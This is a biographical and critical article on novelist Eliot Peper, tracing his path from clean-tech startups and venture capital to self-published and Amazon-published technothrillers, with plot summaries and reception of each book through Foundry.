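# Eliot Peper: from startups and venture capital to technothrillers

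## Startups, venture capital and the Uncommon Stock trilogy, to 2015

Eliot Peper is an American novelist who writes thrillers about technology and the people who control it. He worked in clean technology startups and at a venture capital firm in San Diego before his first novel came out in 2014, when he was 27. He had published twelve books by 2025 and has continued to work for technology companies.

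Peper usually writes technothrillers, suspense novels whose plots depend on how a real or plausible technology works. He came from venture capital, the business of investing in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Venture capital firms take on entrepreneurs-in-residence to assess deals and help the companies they have funded.

### From waste-to-energy to venture capital

Most of the public record of Peper's early jobs comes from Peper himself. His most complete account is an answer he gave in 2015 to readers on Product Hunt, a website where people post and discuss new products. His first job, during college, was at a startup developing a way to turn waste into energy by plasma arc gasification, in which an electric arc heats the waste until it breaks down into a gas that can serve as fuel. He describes the technology in that answer but not his duties. In *Making $3,500/mo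 Writing Tech Thriller Novels*, an interview for people who run small internet businesses, he recalls that first startup as a taste of adventure, and "addicting".

He then studied at UC San Diego's School of Global Policy and Strategy, in the class of 2011. Hommel writes in *Writing novels for the 21st century tech economy*, a profile for the school's news site, that an interest in climate change drew him there. He worked briefly in the school's Laboratory on International Law and Regulation, took a course on energy policy that later informed his novel *Bandwidth*, and spent his summer internship cofounding a startup.

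Hommel writes that after graduating, Peper and Andrea Castillo, a fellow graduate, started a company that advised businesses on entering foreign markets. Peper says he founded it with "a few friends". Its clients were clean technology companies, ranging from energy storage startups to one of the ten largest solar firms in the world.

Greg Horowitt then recruited Peper to T2 Venture Capital as an entrepreneur-in-residence. Peper found and vetted possible investments, and helped advise foreign governments on innovation policy. Much of the time he was what he calls a "drop-in operator", working inside companies the fund had backed to get them past their next growth target. In *Looking Further*, a report on a 2016 conference session, Fritz calls him a "former venture capitalist", which somewhat overstates his role. But the work let him watch deals from the investors' side and then see how the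 people who took the money were affected by it.

### A novel without an outline

Hommel dates the idea for the first book to 2012. By then Peper had read many business books and found some insightful, but he felt that even the best left something out. He expanded on this in March 2014 in a guest post on the blog of Brad Feld, the investor who had become his publisher. Peper wrote that the experts analyse strategy, product development and investment theory but neglect burnout, strained relationships and quarrels within the team. He cited a venture capital truism that startups fail more often because the team falls apart than because the product fails.

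Peper thought fiction could show what founders were thinking and feeling, but he could find hardly any that tried. "This is the book that I wanted to read, but nobody had written it," Fritz quotes him as telling the conference.

One afternoon, while still at the fund, Peper opened a Word document and started on chapter 1. He had no outline and did not join a writers' group. The rough draft took nine months, and he finished it during a long trip through Asia and East Africa. In the acknowledgments of *Uncommon Stock*, Peper (2014) thanks a friend for brainstorming sessions on the beaches of an Indonesian island. When he returned, he did not look for another full-time job. He divided his time about equally between books and consulting, and used his consulting income to fund the books.

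### Brad Feld and FG Press

Peper had written only a few chapters when he emailed them to Feld, whom he had never met. Feld was a partner at Foundry Group, a venture capital firm in Boulder, Colorado, and a cofounder of Techstars, a programme that gives new companies early money and mentors. He had also written several books on startups, and Peper liked his blog. Both men say Feld read the chapters that night and loved them. Feld puts the email about a year before publication, which means early 2013.

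Feld had grown tired of his own publisher. By his figures, the publisher kept an average of 85 percent of a book's proceeds and the author got 15 percent, and it also stood between author and reader. In the fall of 2013, he and his partners decided to start a publishing company, FG Press, and he asked Peper to join as an experiment. Xconomy's *Foundry Group Looking to Disrupt Book Publishing With New Startup*, a news report on the launch in late February 2014, states that authors would receive half the revenue from sales. The press planned eight books for its first year and was separate from Foundry Group, with Dane McDonald as chief executive.

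Peper says he had a rough draft ready by the summer of 2013, while Feld says the first draft was done in January 2014. They probably mean different drafts, since Feld edited the January text. He read it several times over a few weeks, made what he called significant edits and added local Boulder detail. *Uncommon Stock: Version 1.0* came out on 6 March 2014, according to *FG Press and Our First Book* (Feld, 2014), a notice that Foundry Group posted the next day. Feld's enthusiasm for the novel in these posts is plainly sincere, but he had edited the book and was selling it.

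Feld called the category "startup fiction", meaning novels about founding a technology company. He believed people could learn as much from a great novel as from a dry business book, and he wanted to do for startups what John Grisham had done for the law. The comparison implies an audience well beyond the technology industry, and Peper reported early signs of one. Readers with no connection to technology, who had wanted only a page-turner, wrote to say how much they enjoyed the look inside the startup world. *Venture Capitalist Feld Starts Publisher* (Cader, 2014) used the book trade's older term, "techno-thriller", which also fits because the whole plot depends on an algorithm.

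FG Press promoted the novel as if the company in it were real. It created a website for the startup and a Twitter account for its chief executive, Mara Winkel. Winkel gave an interview to the news site Tech.co and published an opinion piece there about security holes in banks. On April Fool's Day, Foundry Group announced that it was leading an investment in the firm. FG Press also gave away ten chapters, and it released the whole book on the website Medium in ten parts, which Peper believed nobody had done with a novel before. Feld refused to print endorsements from well-known people on the cover, because he knew from experience how writers and publishers manufacture them. Techstars also distributed the novels, and Peper told Product Hunt readers that every Techstars founder was receiving them by the time the third book came out.

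It is unclear how many copies the marketing sold. Peper says the book debuted at number eight in its category. Later, with five novels out, he said that if he were starting again he would put far less effort into marketing and far more into writing.

### Mara Winkel's company

*Version 1.0* opens with Mara as a student at the University of Colorado, planning to go to law school largely because her parents are lawyers. Her best friend, James Chen, a computer science student, tells her over coffee that he is dropping out. A professor had asked him to grade final assignments from seventy mathematics students. Each took an hour to read properly, so James wrote a program, Mosaic, to flag the mistakes. At first it caught wrong answers, and later it could identify the step where a proof went wrong. After James added machine learning so that Mosaic could adapt to different problems, it began to flag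 assignments in which he could see nothing wrong. He looked for a bug for two weeks before he realized that the students had copied.

The episode is a neat explanation of what programmers call anomaly detection. Nobody tells Mosaic what cheating looks like. It works out how the logic in a body of data normally runs and picks out whatever does not fit, and the same approach can be tried on bank records, where the thing that does not fit may be a disguised payment. James has a second demonstration, the board game go. He beat Mosaic ninety-five times in a row and then began to lose, at a time when, he tells Mara, computers could not beat even moderately good players. (DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol two years after the book appeared.)

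The two friends start a company, Mozaik, against their parents' wishes, and apply the program to forensic accounting, the search for fraud in financial records. This sets them against people with money to hide; the FictionDB blurb for *Uncommon Stock* mentions drug cartels. Peper's Product Hunt summary of the second book, *Power Play*, advertises sex, murder and venture capital, and says the founders are caught up in a money-laundering conspiracy.

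According to Men Reading Books' *Uncommon Stock* (2016), a review on a readers' blog, the third book, *Exit Strategy*, begins its conflict when officials conclude that the software works and a new law requires every financial institution to use it. Mara has to raise a lot of money quickly to meet the demand. The villain, Lars, has already killed people close to the founders and threatens to kill more unless they cooperate. He plans to become the biggest money launderer in the world by planting a bug in the program. Meanwhile, the company is heading toward an IPO, the first sale of its shares to the public. The heroine wins a fortune in the end, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Peper, Eliot*.

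Peper has said that he invented the characters and plot but drew on his work and friends in the startup world for the setting and story. The passages about running a company support this. In one, quoted in a reader's review of the first book on Product Hunt, Mara has spent three months looking for investors and says that everyone wants to buy her a coffee and hear the story, but nobody will make a decision. When she storms out of a negotiation with a key employee, her adviser asks what she would think of a chief executive who did that. The novel also repeats, almost word for word, the truism about imploding teams from Peper's guest post. In the acknowledgments, Peper credits more than twenty people from business and investment with lessons and stories, and Horowitt with introducing him to venture capital.

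Peper researched the crime in the trilogy by interviewing federal special agents, money-laundering investigators and cybersecurity experts. For the IPO storyline, he talked to chief executives who had taken several companies public. He found financial crime alarming enough to write about it directly in a second guest post for Feld in August 2015. He argued that banks and government agencies adopted software decades ago and have added new code on top of old ever since, because patching is cheaper than rebuilding. Criminals, he wrote, move money through the gaps with help from corrupt insiders and legal loopholes. He said regulators were poorly placed to notice, citing a federal audit which found that many examiners in charge of banks' information security had little or no training in the field. He wanted the systems rebuilt and thought the change might come from "a garage in Boulder".

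The trilogy is less hopeful than the essay, which makes it more interesting. Mozaik is exactly the repair Peper calls for, built by the kind of people he hopes will build it. But once the law makes every bank depend on one program, a criminal can get a hold over two young founders instead of finding the weak spot in each bank. Mara sees this in the third book: "You found leverage over people, and then turned them into your pawns." Her need for cash adds to the danger, because a company that has to grow at once cannot be selective about whom it works with. The books still portray founders very warmly, and one is handsomely rewarded at the end, but the danger comes from the company's success. In the adviser's speeches, the work hurts the founders themselves (grey hairs, and holes they dig for themselves), and by the third book it hurts other people too.

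There is little independent criticism of the trilogy. The Product Hunt reviewer gave *Version 1.0* four stars out of five, but had reservations about the prose and thought Mara's main opponent did not challenge her enough. He was also planning to write startup fiction, so he had some stake in the genre. The SF Encyclopedia describes the series as startups against established technology firms, which does not seem to fit a plot about money launderers. It finds Peper's later Analog books more interesting.

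### The end of FG Press

FG Press fell behind its plan to publish eight books in its first year. By Feld's count, its fifth was not due until mid-November 2014. Peper says that the press decided to close and the rights to his books reverted to him. Feld said in May 2016 that it had failed. Neither man dates the closure, but Peper had the rights back by February 2016, when Binder (2016), in *Eliot Peper interview with David Alan Binder*, recorded him as having three self-published novels.

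The closure has confused the catalogue records. The SF Encyclopedia lists all three books under CreateSpace, the Amazon service through which Peper later sold his paperbacks, and dates both sequels to 2015. The entry cannot be based on the first editions, because the copyright page of *Version 1.0* names FG Press. Peper and Feld both say that FG Press also published *Power Play*. Its official release date was 3 December, which must mean 2014, because the third book was already out when Feld ran the guest post of 14 August 2015. *Exit Strategy* is therefore the only one of the three first published in 2015, and Peper published it himself.

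By March 2016 Peper was presenting independent publishing as a choice. In Writers and Authors' *Interview with Eliot Peper* (2016), he said that creative control gave him the best chance to improve his craft and build a community of fans. That may well be true, but Feld says FG Press would probably have published Peper's next novel, *Cumulus*, if the press had survived. Peper now paid for editing and production himself, at about $10,000 a book.

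## Cumulus and the Analog trilogy, 2016 to 2019

Peper self-published his fourth novel, *Cumulus*, on 5 May 2016. Unlike the startup in the Uncommon books, the technology company in *Cumulus* is already dominant, and the story is about the people who have to live with its dominance.

### An Oakland novel

Peper grew up in Oakland, California, and moved back a few years before *Cumulus* came out. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Cumulus author Eliot Peper*, from July 2016, he said that his city lies in the global hub of new technology, yet many parts of it feel like a different universe. There had been a triple homicide on his block the year before and a drive-by shooting 40 feet behind him the previous month. He also drew on his work at startups and the venture fund, saying that very different worlds become easy to imagine once you see what people are actually building.

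He gave a more political account to Book Your Sales, a website where authors explain how they marketed their books. He called economic inequality the greatest threat facing the United States. He also thought that the largest technology companies had become more powerful than many nation states, so political institutions needed to be remade. He later explored that second idea in three more novels.

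The company in the book, also called Cumulus, sells almost everything a well-off person needs. Gizmodo's *Cumulus is a Terrifying Look at Our Future Silicon Valley Dystopia* lists a taxi service (Fleet), a market for freelance work (Lancer) and a private school system (Learner). Popular Science adds Backend, which instantly copies everyone's data to the company's servers. People who cannot pay the subscriptions scramble for what is left. The rich live in Green Zones, gated districts where cameras track every stranger who enters. Private guards throw out anyone without a visitor's pass after a check of the person's online profile.

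Peper tells the story through three characters. Lilly Miyamoto photographs rich people's weddings on film, and her livelihood depends on the ratings they give her. Huian Li founded and runs Cumulus. Graham Chandler, a former spy, does Huian's secret work. After a job goes badly, Lilly gets into trouble with private security in a Green Zone. Huian rescues her, which sets off the events that follow.

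Cumulus gains political power without an election or coup. To run its services, it has to know where people travel and what they store, and its customers hand over this information for convenience. When Huian wants to complete a difficult merger, she sends Chandler to apply pressure. The company can alter information and take over cars, and its surveillance somehow ignores Chandler, so he can work in the open. The data Cumulus collected to serve people now gives it power over anyone in its way. Chandler also has plans of his own, and his ability to use the system unseen turns out to matter more than owning it. Popular Science questions whether he works for Huian or the other way around.

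Popular Science preferred the book to Dave Eggers's *The Circle* (2013), a satire about a similar company, and praised its speed and clear prose. GeekDad's *‘Cumulus’ Is a Make-You-Think Novel About Tomorrow* (2016) liked how little Peper had needed to exaggerate existing technology. Gizmodo's reviewer loved the details of the company and the Green Zones but thought the world was stronger than the story and found Chandler's past and motives vague. This weakens the novel, because Chandler is the character who turns the data into power, and a reader who cannot tell why he does it learns less about how it might happen.

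### The launch and the money

Months before publication, Peper happened to meet Cyrus Farivar, a journalist at the technology news site Ars Technica, in an Oakland bar. Farivar asked for a review copy and wrote the first review. On launch day, the review drew more than two thousand upvotes on Reddit's r/books forum and reached the site's front page. Peper told Book Your Sales that this brought tens of thousands of clicks and thousands of sales, and that reviews in Businessweek, Popular Science and TechCrunch followed.

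In a guest post that June, *Five Things I Learned Self-Publishing My Novel, Cumulus*, Peper described the novel's first 24 hours. It became Amazon's number one bestseller in cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that sets advanced technology among social decay. A dozen agencies and production companies asked about rights. The book also raised "thousands of dollars" for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Chapter 510, which teaches writing and reading to children in Oakland. Two days later William Gibson, the best-known cyberpunk novelist, called to talk about the book.

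These figures are Peper's own, but they are consistent with one another. At his usual ebook price of $4.99, a thousand copies bring in about $5,000 before Amazon takes its share. He had promised the charities the first six months of proceeds, so he gave away the income from his books' busiest period up to then.

With five novels out, Peper said he earned about $3,500 a month from them. That income fell as low as $500 and could rise above $10,000 around a launch or good press coverage. He sold hundreds of copies in an average month but only dozens in some, and about 95 percent of his direct sales went through Amazon. Each book had earned back its production costs, but he said the work was "nowhere near profitable" once he counted his time. At that rate the novels brought in about $42,000 a year, and in 2016 he had two new ones to pay for, which probably explains why he kept consulting.

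The review that made *Cumulus* a success came from a conversation in a bar, and Peper has said he wishes he knew how to repeat it. He also worked hard at publicity. He wrote to many reviewers of similar novels, but only about a tenth replied, and fewer than half of those did anything. Peper disagrees with *After 6 self-published books, best-selling author signs with 47 North*, in which his book designers, The Frontispiece, attribute his success to hard work and research and call it "not a case of luck or circumstance".

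### Two short projects and a contract

Peper finished a rough draft of his next novel, *Neon Fever Dream*, the week before *Cumulus* appeared. The novel, due out in August 2016, is about a dark secret at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Bound, a publisher of digital serials, bought the right to adapt both books.

The novella *True Blue* followed in 2017. Feld says David Cohen, his Techstars cofounder, inspired a story about discrimination, which is almost certainly this one. Peper's working title was "Blue Eyes", and the designers put a blue-eyed face on the cover. The University of Colorado Boulder's speaker biography, *Eliot Peper*, credits him as co-creator of an award-winning website for the story.

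He then signed with 47North, Amazon Publishing's science fiction imprint, for the novel that became *Bandwidth*. The designers' count of six earlier self-published books includes the two that FG Press first published. The terms of the 47North deal do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether he committed to all three Analog books at once. Gibson had advised him by phone never to sign a multi-book deal. The designers, however, knew from the start that *Bandwidth* would open a trilogy, and had to devise a cover style for two sequels Peper had not yet written.

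Amazon already handled nearly all of Peper's sales, so the contract changed the form of his books more than where people bought them. He had been selling paperbacks at $11.99, and 47North issued hardcovers at $24.95 and audiobooks on CD. The trade press now reviewed his books before publication. He kept his designers but gave up some of the control he had praised in 2016. He had approved the cover of *Neon Fever Dream* in a one-line email, whereas *Bandwidth* took many concepts and several changes of direction before the designers found one that "worked for everyone involved". The three novels appeared in just over a year.

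### Bandwidth: changing minds with true facts

In *'Bandwidth' Examines How Our Feeds Create Our Reality*, an interview for the Chicago Review of Books, Peper told Faraudo (2018) how *Bandwidth* began. During the long run-up to the 2016 presidential election, he noticed that he was reading a lot of news, mostly because people had shared it on social media, and that it left him "depressed, disgusted, and disempowered". He tried opening the Kindle app whenever he would have opened Facebook, and felt better informed. He concluded that he had let other people decide what he thought about.

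Peper took the other half of the plot from climate policy. He told Hommel that people know how to fix climate change but cannot agree to do it, which makes it a problem of human collaboration. *Bandwidth* combines these two concerns. If what a few powerful people think is preventing an agreement, and a stream of information shapes their thinking, then whoever controls the stream could make an agreement possible.

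In the novel, most people see the world through that stream, called the feed. It combines social media, search and news with augmented reality, which lays digital images over the user's surroundings. One company, Commonwealth, runs it nearly everywhere. In New Books Network's *Eliot Peper, "Borderless" (47North, 2018)* (2018), Peper suggests imagining all of today's internet giants "times a thousand". Algorithms tailor the feed to each user. It is absent only at Analog, the social club that gives the trilogy its name. Peper told Shenoy (2018), in *Today cranked up to 12*, that he used the club as designers use empty space, so that the feed's absence would show readers how much it does.

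The main character, Dag Calhoun, is a partner in a lobbying firm who helps clients get rich after Southern California has burned and the Arctic has thawed. He once persuaded the government to abandon California to its wildfires, which won an oil baron billions of dollars in refugee contracts. Authorlink's *Bandwidth* identifies the oil baron as Lowell Harding, for whom Dag also opened pristine land to drilling and now has to stop a carbon tax. While working for another client, Commonwealth, Dag meets Emily Kim, who leads a secret group of activists on an island off the grid.

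Emily's group, the Island, is made up of hackers and psychologists who have found a backdoor into the feed and use it to influence powerful people one at a time. Peper says they are "sorting, ordering, and surfacing true facts", so that a minister or an executive sees certain stories sooner and more often than others. Over several years the target's opinions on climate policy shift, and he believes he changed his own mind. Checking the facts would not expose the scheme, because they are all correct. The target would have to know what had been left out, and he would look for that in the same feed. Dag learns that the Island has been doing this to him for years and now wants him as a double agent.

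Reviewers mostly admired the book. In its review, *Bandwidth* (2018), Publishers Weekly found the future very credible and said Peper guided the story "with a sure hand". The review ran on 5 March 2018, twelve days before newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. When Faraudo asked whether he had seen this coming, Peper declined the credit and said that science fiction is about the present. Kirkus was cooler, calling the novel "worth a look", according to the publisher's selected praise on the website of the bookseller World of Books.

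The most prominent review appeared in the New York Times Book Review, and Feld quoted it at length in *NY Times Book Review of Eliot Peper's Bandwidth* (2018). The critic was probably Amal El-Mohtar, since the review compares the novel with *Trail of Lightning*, which El-Mohtar reviewed in the 24 June issue, according to Author Wars' *Trail of Lightning*. The critic read *Bandwidth* "in a single fascinated sitting" and liked Dag's loneliness and the value he places on his few friends. But the critic felt that part of the plot left "a bad taste" because it depends on the idea that someone can deliberately shape another person's sexual tastes, the same logic that lies behind claims about "curing" homosexuality.

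The objection concerns the ethics of the plot as well as its treatment of women. Peper describes the method as activists merely putting facts in a certain order, which makes it sound close to editing a newspaper. But a feed that can alter desire works on parts of a person that facts do not reach, and nobody could defend it as a way of informing people.

In *Eliot Peper wants to help you find the future* (2018), *Seattle Review of Books* had raised a related worry, that a hardboiled thriller about a man called Dag Calhoun might put readers off. Peper replied that Dag was the first straight man he had used as a sole protagonist, and that he had tried to play with the conventions. He was also surprised that readers called the novel dystopian, since he saw beautiful things in its future too.

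### Borderless: a company becomes a state

*Borderless* came out on 30 October 2018, according to Audible's *The Analog Novels*. Its protagonist is Diana, a former government spy who now works freelance and lives with Dag. Her old mentor, a Washington strategist named Helen, asks her to find damaging information about Commonwealth. Diana obeys, then discovers that Helen is using her to prepare a political coup. Helen wants to nationalize the company and put the feed under American control.

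Diana turns against Helen, and in doing so shows Commonwealth's leaders that they already run something much like a state. In *Bandwidth* they had thought of the company as a neutral network that gave users what they wanted. By the end of *Borderless* it is a sovereign power. The Island had tried to bring about a carbon tax in secret. Commonwealth writes one into its terms of service, and governments give in because their countries cannot do without the feed.

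In the East Bay Express article *Technology, Politics Collide in Eliot Peper’s ‘Borderless’*, Peper called citizenship "a collective fiction" and traced the nation state to the Treaty of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. "The internet is breaking the Treaty of Westphalia," he said. He argued that Google had become a geopolitical force without a seat at the United Nations, that Silicon Valley had not come to terms with its power, and that Washington did not understand how technology was changing power. While writing, he often thought of his grandmother, who had smuggled people and information for the Dutch resistance during the Second World War, when borders and states were matters of life and death for her.

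Publishers Weekly's review of *Borderless* (2018) noted that Diana fights Helen mainly through discussions in boardrooms and government offices, but said the suspense made up for the lack of action. The boardrooms suit the subject, since such a transfer of power would take place there. But Peper makes Diana's choice easier by having only plotters try to bring Commonwealth under public authority, and Helen wants the feed for one country. The choice would have been much harder if a parliament or an international body had an honest claim to regulate the company.

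### Breach: who governs Commonwealth?

*Breach* followed on 14 May 2019, and its story begins about ten years later. Wolf (2019), in *Eliot Peper, "Breach" (47North, 2019)*, writes that Commonwealth has since opened borders and replaced national currencies with its own "feed credits". (A month after the novel appeared, Facebook announced a digital currency, Libra, which never launched.) The company is now considering charging membership fees that rise with a user's net worth and spending the profits on infrastructure for the poor.

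This is effectively a wealth tax. Rich people can move money out of a national tax office's reach, but nobody can live comfortably without the feed, so the new fee would be almost impossible to escape. Lowell Harding, Dag's old client, calls it "worse than the French Revolution" and is ready to kill to prevent it. Emily Kim has to come out of hiding to stop him. She has spent the years since *Bandwidth* in an illegal fight club on a tropical island, where, according to the publisher's description on NetGalley, she hardly cares whether she wins.

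Wolf points out that giant corporations in science fiction rarely try to do good. Peper meant his portrayal of one that does as advice. He told Wolf that companies with so much power "need to look in the mirror" and make decisions for the long term rather than for the next quarterly report. On the reader's blog Critiquing Chemist (2019), the reviewer gave *Breach* 4.5 out of 5 and was glad to find Dag settled with Diana and their twins.

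### Manipulation for a good end

Emily's group has a stronger case than it may seem. Peper told *Seattle Review of Books* that nobody can use so much information without a filter, and that the people who depend on these filters cannot see how they work. Some filter always determines which true facts people see first. He also told Faraudo that Facebook and Google had for years auctioned their users' attention to advertisers, including political campaigns. On this view, the Island is only doing what others already do for money, but to protect the climate, and the harm it wants to prevent is enormous.

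What happened to Dag counts against this. He did not know that anyone was steering him, whereas a user of an ordinary feed at least knows that a company is choosing what to show. He therefore had no chance to object, and he cannot tell afterwards which of his convictions are his own. The Island also had to be right about climate policy, each person it worked on and what the changes would do, and because it worked in secret, nobody outside could correct it.

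The trilogy's plot tends to count against the Island, though no character settles the argument. Emily punishes herself for years for what she did, and *Using science fiction to understand the future of the web*, an early 2019 ZDNet review of all three books, describes *Breach* as the story of her coming to terms with the harm to her friends and family. The carbon tax succeeds once Commonwealth imposes it openly. Governments can read the clause and argue about it, which Dag could never do with his feed, but they can hardly refuse it. Peper has replaced deception with compulsion, which is an improvement only if someone can hold the company to account.

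The later books are less reassuring on that point than the carbon tax suggests. Critiquing Chemist mentions that Dag, Diana and another character, Javier, share a secret in *Breach*, apparently about a backdoor that Emily wrongly thinks Commonwealth's board knows about. If so, a few well-meaning people have kept the means of the original crime, or at least the knowledge of it, from the board, which governs the feed.

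Peper's advice to readers was more personal. "The feed can only control you if you let it," he told Shenoy, and he recommended choosing one's reading carefully and making time for reflection. He did not want people to disconnect, because he thought the internet had become part of civilization. The advice is sensible for someone scrolling through Facebook in a queue, but it would not have helped Dag, who did not know there was anything to resist. The trilogy is more convincing than the advice because it shows a clever and worldly man failing to notice that he is being controlled.

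The ZDNet reviewer was satisfied with the story's ending but still wanted to know how the real internet could become "something democratic". Commonwealth gets better leaders and policies over the three novels, but in *Breach* the company still decides what the rich will pay.

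## From Veil to Ensorcelled, 2020 to 2025

A year after *Breach*, Peper returned to self-publishing. *Veil* came out on 20 May 2020, according to the readers' catalogue BookWyrm, followed by *Reap3r* and *Foundry*. The hardcovers had list prices of $35 to $40, well above those of the Analog books.

Peper does not appear to have said publicly why he left 47North, and Amazon may not have made an offer for another book. His later remarks show why independence suited him. In *Speculative fiction is a prism to understand people*, a 2022 podcast from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, he said that his early email campaigns, his advertising experiments, and the website and opinion piece for Mara Winkel's fictional startup were fun but did nothing to bring in new readers. He had come to believe that people find novels almost entirely through recommendations from someone they trust, so he now sends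 copies to a few people he expects to love the book and asks them for nothing. That belief gives him less reason to share control with a publisher in return for its marketing.

In Miles & Mountains' *Where Imagination Meets Wilderness with Eliot Pepers*, an outdoors podcast from October 2025, he also said that publishers expect a book to be the normal length for its genre, and that his own books are hard to market because they mix several genres. By then he had also begun selling signed copies through his website and walking them to the post office. He made these comments years after *Breach*, so they explain why he stayed independent better than why he left.

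### Veil: changing everyone's climate

Peper got the idea for *Veil* from a podcast in which the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed the journalist Charles C. Mann. Mann described research into solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Peper had never heard of it and decided on the spot to write a novel about it. He told this story in December 2021 to the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative (C2G, 2022), which worked to get governments to consider rules for such technologies. After the podcast, he read Mann's book *The Wizard and the Prophet* and Oliver Morton's *The Planet Remade*, then scientific papers, and he interviewed experts.

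In the best-known method, which imitates a volcanic eruption, aircraft would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to scatter some of the incoming sunlight. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, it released 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the haze temporarily cooled the globe by about 0.5 °C, according to a Physics World review of Morton's book. Such a haze settles out within a few years, so aircraft would have to keep replenishing it, and the greenhouse gases would still be there if they stopped. According to van der Zee, in *Geoengineering*, even Gernot Wagner, who has spent much of his life thinking about the idea, calls it "nuts" in the first line of his book.

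No country can keep the effects within its borders. ASEE Prism's *Pie in the Sky?* (2016), another review of Morton, mentions a model in which a veil that shielded China from extreme heat would bring damaging cold to India. Peper said that California, his own state, could not do this for Californians without doing it to everyone else. He was also struck by how cheap it would be, at least in theory. Any government or non-governmental group could try it, and the rest of the world could then decide only how to respond.

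In *Veil*, Zia León's mother, Miranda, dies in a heat wave that kills twenty million people, and Zia gives up a promising diplomatic career to lead aid missions to places ruined by drought, fire and rising seas. According to the jacket text in Past Forward's *Veil*, someone has hijacked the climate without her knowledge, and a world war is looming. Men Reading Books' *Veil* (2020) describes her father, Santiago, as "a brilliant but maniacal scientist" and the friends she made at a Swiss boarding school as a second family. One of them, the journalist Galang, tells her that there are no natural disasters, "only human disasters revealed by nature".

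Peper has summed up *Veil* as the question of what would happen if a single person could take over the global climate. C2G's interviewer described a story in which vested interests capture a secret programme, followed by a more hopeful turn to international governance. That turn brings an honest public claim to control the technology, which was missing in *Borderless*.

Keeping the programme secret makes the novel's moral question easier. Almost everyone can object to a hidden programme once it comes to light. It would be much harder to condemn a government that had just lost millions of its people to heat and began spraying openly to save the rest, even though its neighbours might still suffer. Peper conceded to C2G that he had used "some dramatic license" to keep the novel's programme hidden, and said that a real one could be "very, very messy" whether or not it was secret. He thought nations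 could eventually agree on a fair approach, much as kindergartners learn to share, but that it would take far longer than people expect. He said he would be worried if somebody discovered a secret programme the following year.

The interviewer also asked whether a thriller like *Veil* might feed conspiracy theories. Peper said it absolutely would, for people who already believed in them. He hoped it would make others curious, and pointed out that most of his readers had never heard of geoengineering.

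The science fiction novelist Kim Stanley Robinson was surprised when Peper sent him an advance copy of *Veil* and asked for an endorsement, because his own next novel, *The Ministry for the Future*, also opened with a heat wave that kills twenty million and sets off a geoengineering programme. The two had been reading the same papers. Robinson called *Veil* "the best kind of science fiction". C2G's executive director praised it as the tale the world needed, although his organisation had an obvious interest in a novel that argued for its cause. Men Reading Books found the characters believable and the plot convincing, but its reviewer acknowledged having read all of Peper's novels. Independent criticism of *Veil* is otherwise scarce.

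### Reap3r: investing in people

*Veil* centres on a single technology, while *Reap3r* has several, including a quantum computer, an engineered virus and an app for hiring killers. Peper announced *Reap3r* on 18 May 2022 as "A near-future thriller about a blockchain murder market", a line that still appears on Product Hunt's *Reap3r* (2022). So this is the book he means when he says in interviews that he once invented a cryptocurrency market for murders. A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers keep jointly, so there is no bank to refuse or report a transaction.

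The fullest public account of the plot of *Reap3r* is a Goodreads review by a reader called Don. Sansome Haverford runs an investment company, Human Capital, and tells investors "We bet on people", rather than on technology or even companies. One of those people is Luki Zubiri, a Basque programmer building a quantum computer at a firm called Q. Another is Geoff Rossi, a virologist whose artificial virus escaped from his laboratory and killed millions before he produced a vaccine. The vaccine made Human Capital rich, and Haverford has concealed where the virus came from. Devon Chaiket, whose podcast is running out of money, is offered a sponsorship that looks too good to be true.

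Luki plans to finish his contract and then give the technology away. Haverford's associate Paul Valery, who has secret government connections, wants to use it to keep a copy of everything ever held on any connected computer, so he can search the past for secrets. The quantum computer presumably matters because a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects old data. When Devon persuades the two scientists to tell the truth, killers hired through the app come after all three.

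Haverford's sales pitch is the most flattering description venture capitalists give of their work. Peper believed a version of it when he wrote in his first guest post for Feld that startups live or die by their people. In *Reap3r*, that insight becomes a means of control, because an investor who has studied what drives his protégés also knows what they need and what they are hiding.

Peper added the murder market to the book late. He recalls starting it in the autumn of 2019, on a trip around the world, after reading Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* in the Galápagos Islands. He also admired the loosely connected stories of David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas*. He went through his notes for unused characters, scenes and ideas and tried to fit them into one story, instead of researching one subject. He had already set the story in the aftermath of a pandemic when he flew home, ten days before California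 locked down.

He finished the draft in June 2020 and thought it was the best thing he had ever written. His advance readers asked why the characters did what they did, and he could not answer. After months of failed attempts to fix the draft, he remembered an unpublished short story about a venture capitalist who gives a TED talk while an on-demand assassin stalks his competition. He worked the story into the novel, reinvented main characters and expanded the draft by half. The revision took more than twice as long as the draft.

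Some readers still found problems with how the book fit together. Jamedi, who reviewed it as a semifinal judge for the Self-Published Science Fiction Competition, liked the characters best but thought the setup was too long for such a quick second half. Isabelle complained on Goodreads that the characters did not come together until more than halfway through and that the ending felt rushed. Paul Ataua "spent most of the book waiting for it to start". In *REAP3R by Eliot Peper* (2022), Critiquing Chemist was much warmer, giving an advance copy 4.5 out of 5, but called a pair of high-tech glasses "a convenient crutch to save the day" and wanted to know who had created the murder app. These are close to the questions that Peper's advance readers had asked him in 2020, which suggests that his fixes only partly worked.

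The reviews on the website of the bookseller Abbey's were general praise for Peper. The New York Times Book Review quote came from its review of *Bandwidth*, Robinson's came from his endorsement of *Veil*, and Feld, who is also quoted, is a friend of Peper's.

### Foundry: why states want chips

After his trouble with *Reap3r*, Peper wrote his next novel without a plan. He woke in the night with one image from a dream, made a note, and decided in the morning that it was a "killer opening line". He then wrote the book sentence by sentence, adding whatever interested him, as he explained in Lux Capital's December 2023 podcast *Eliot Peper's new novel 'Foundry' and the Future*. At the time, he was interested in how people make computer chips.

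The Dutch company ASML builds a room-sized machine that drops a tiny bead of molten tin into a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens the bead and a stronger one vaporizes it. The vapour gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength than visible light. Mirrors bounce this light off a pattern, shrink the image and project it onto silicon, where it draws the circuit. The machine needs a vacuum because air would absorb the light, and it has to repeat the sequence 50,000 times a second. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, Peper says in Lux Capital's *The Orthogonal Bet*, and nobody else makes them.

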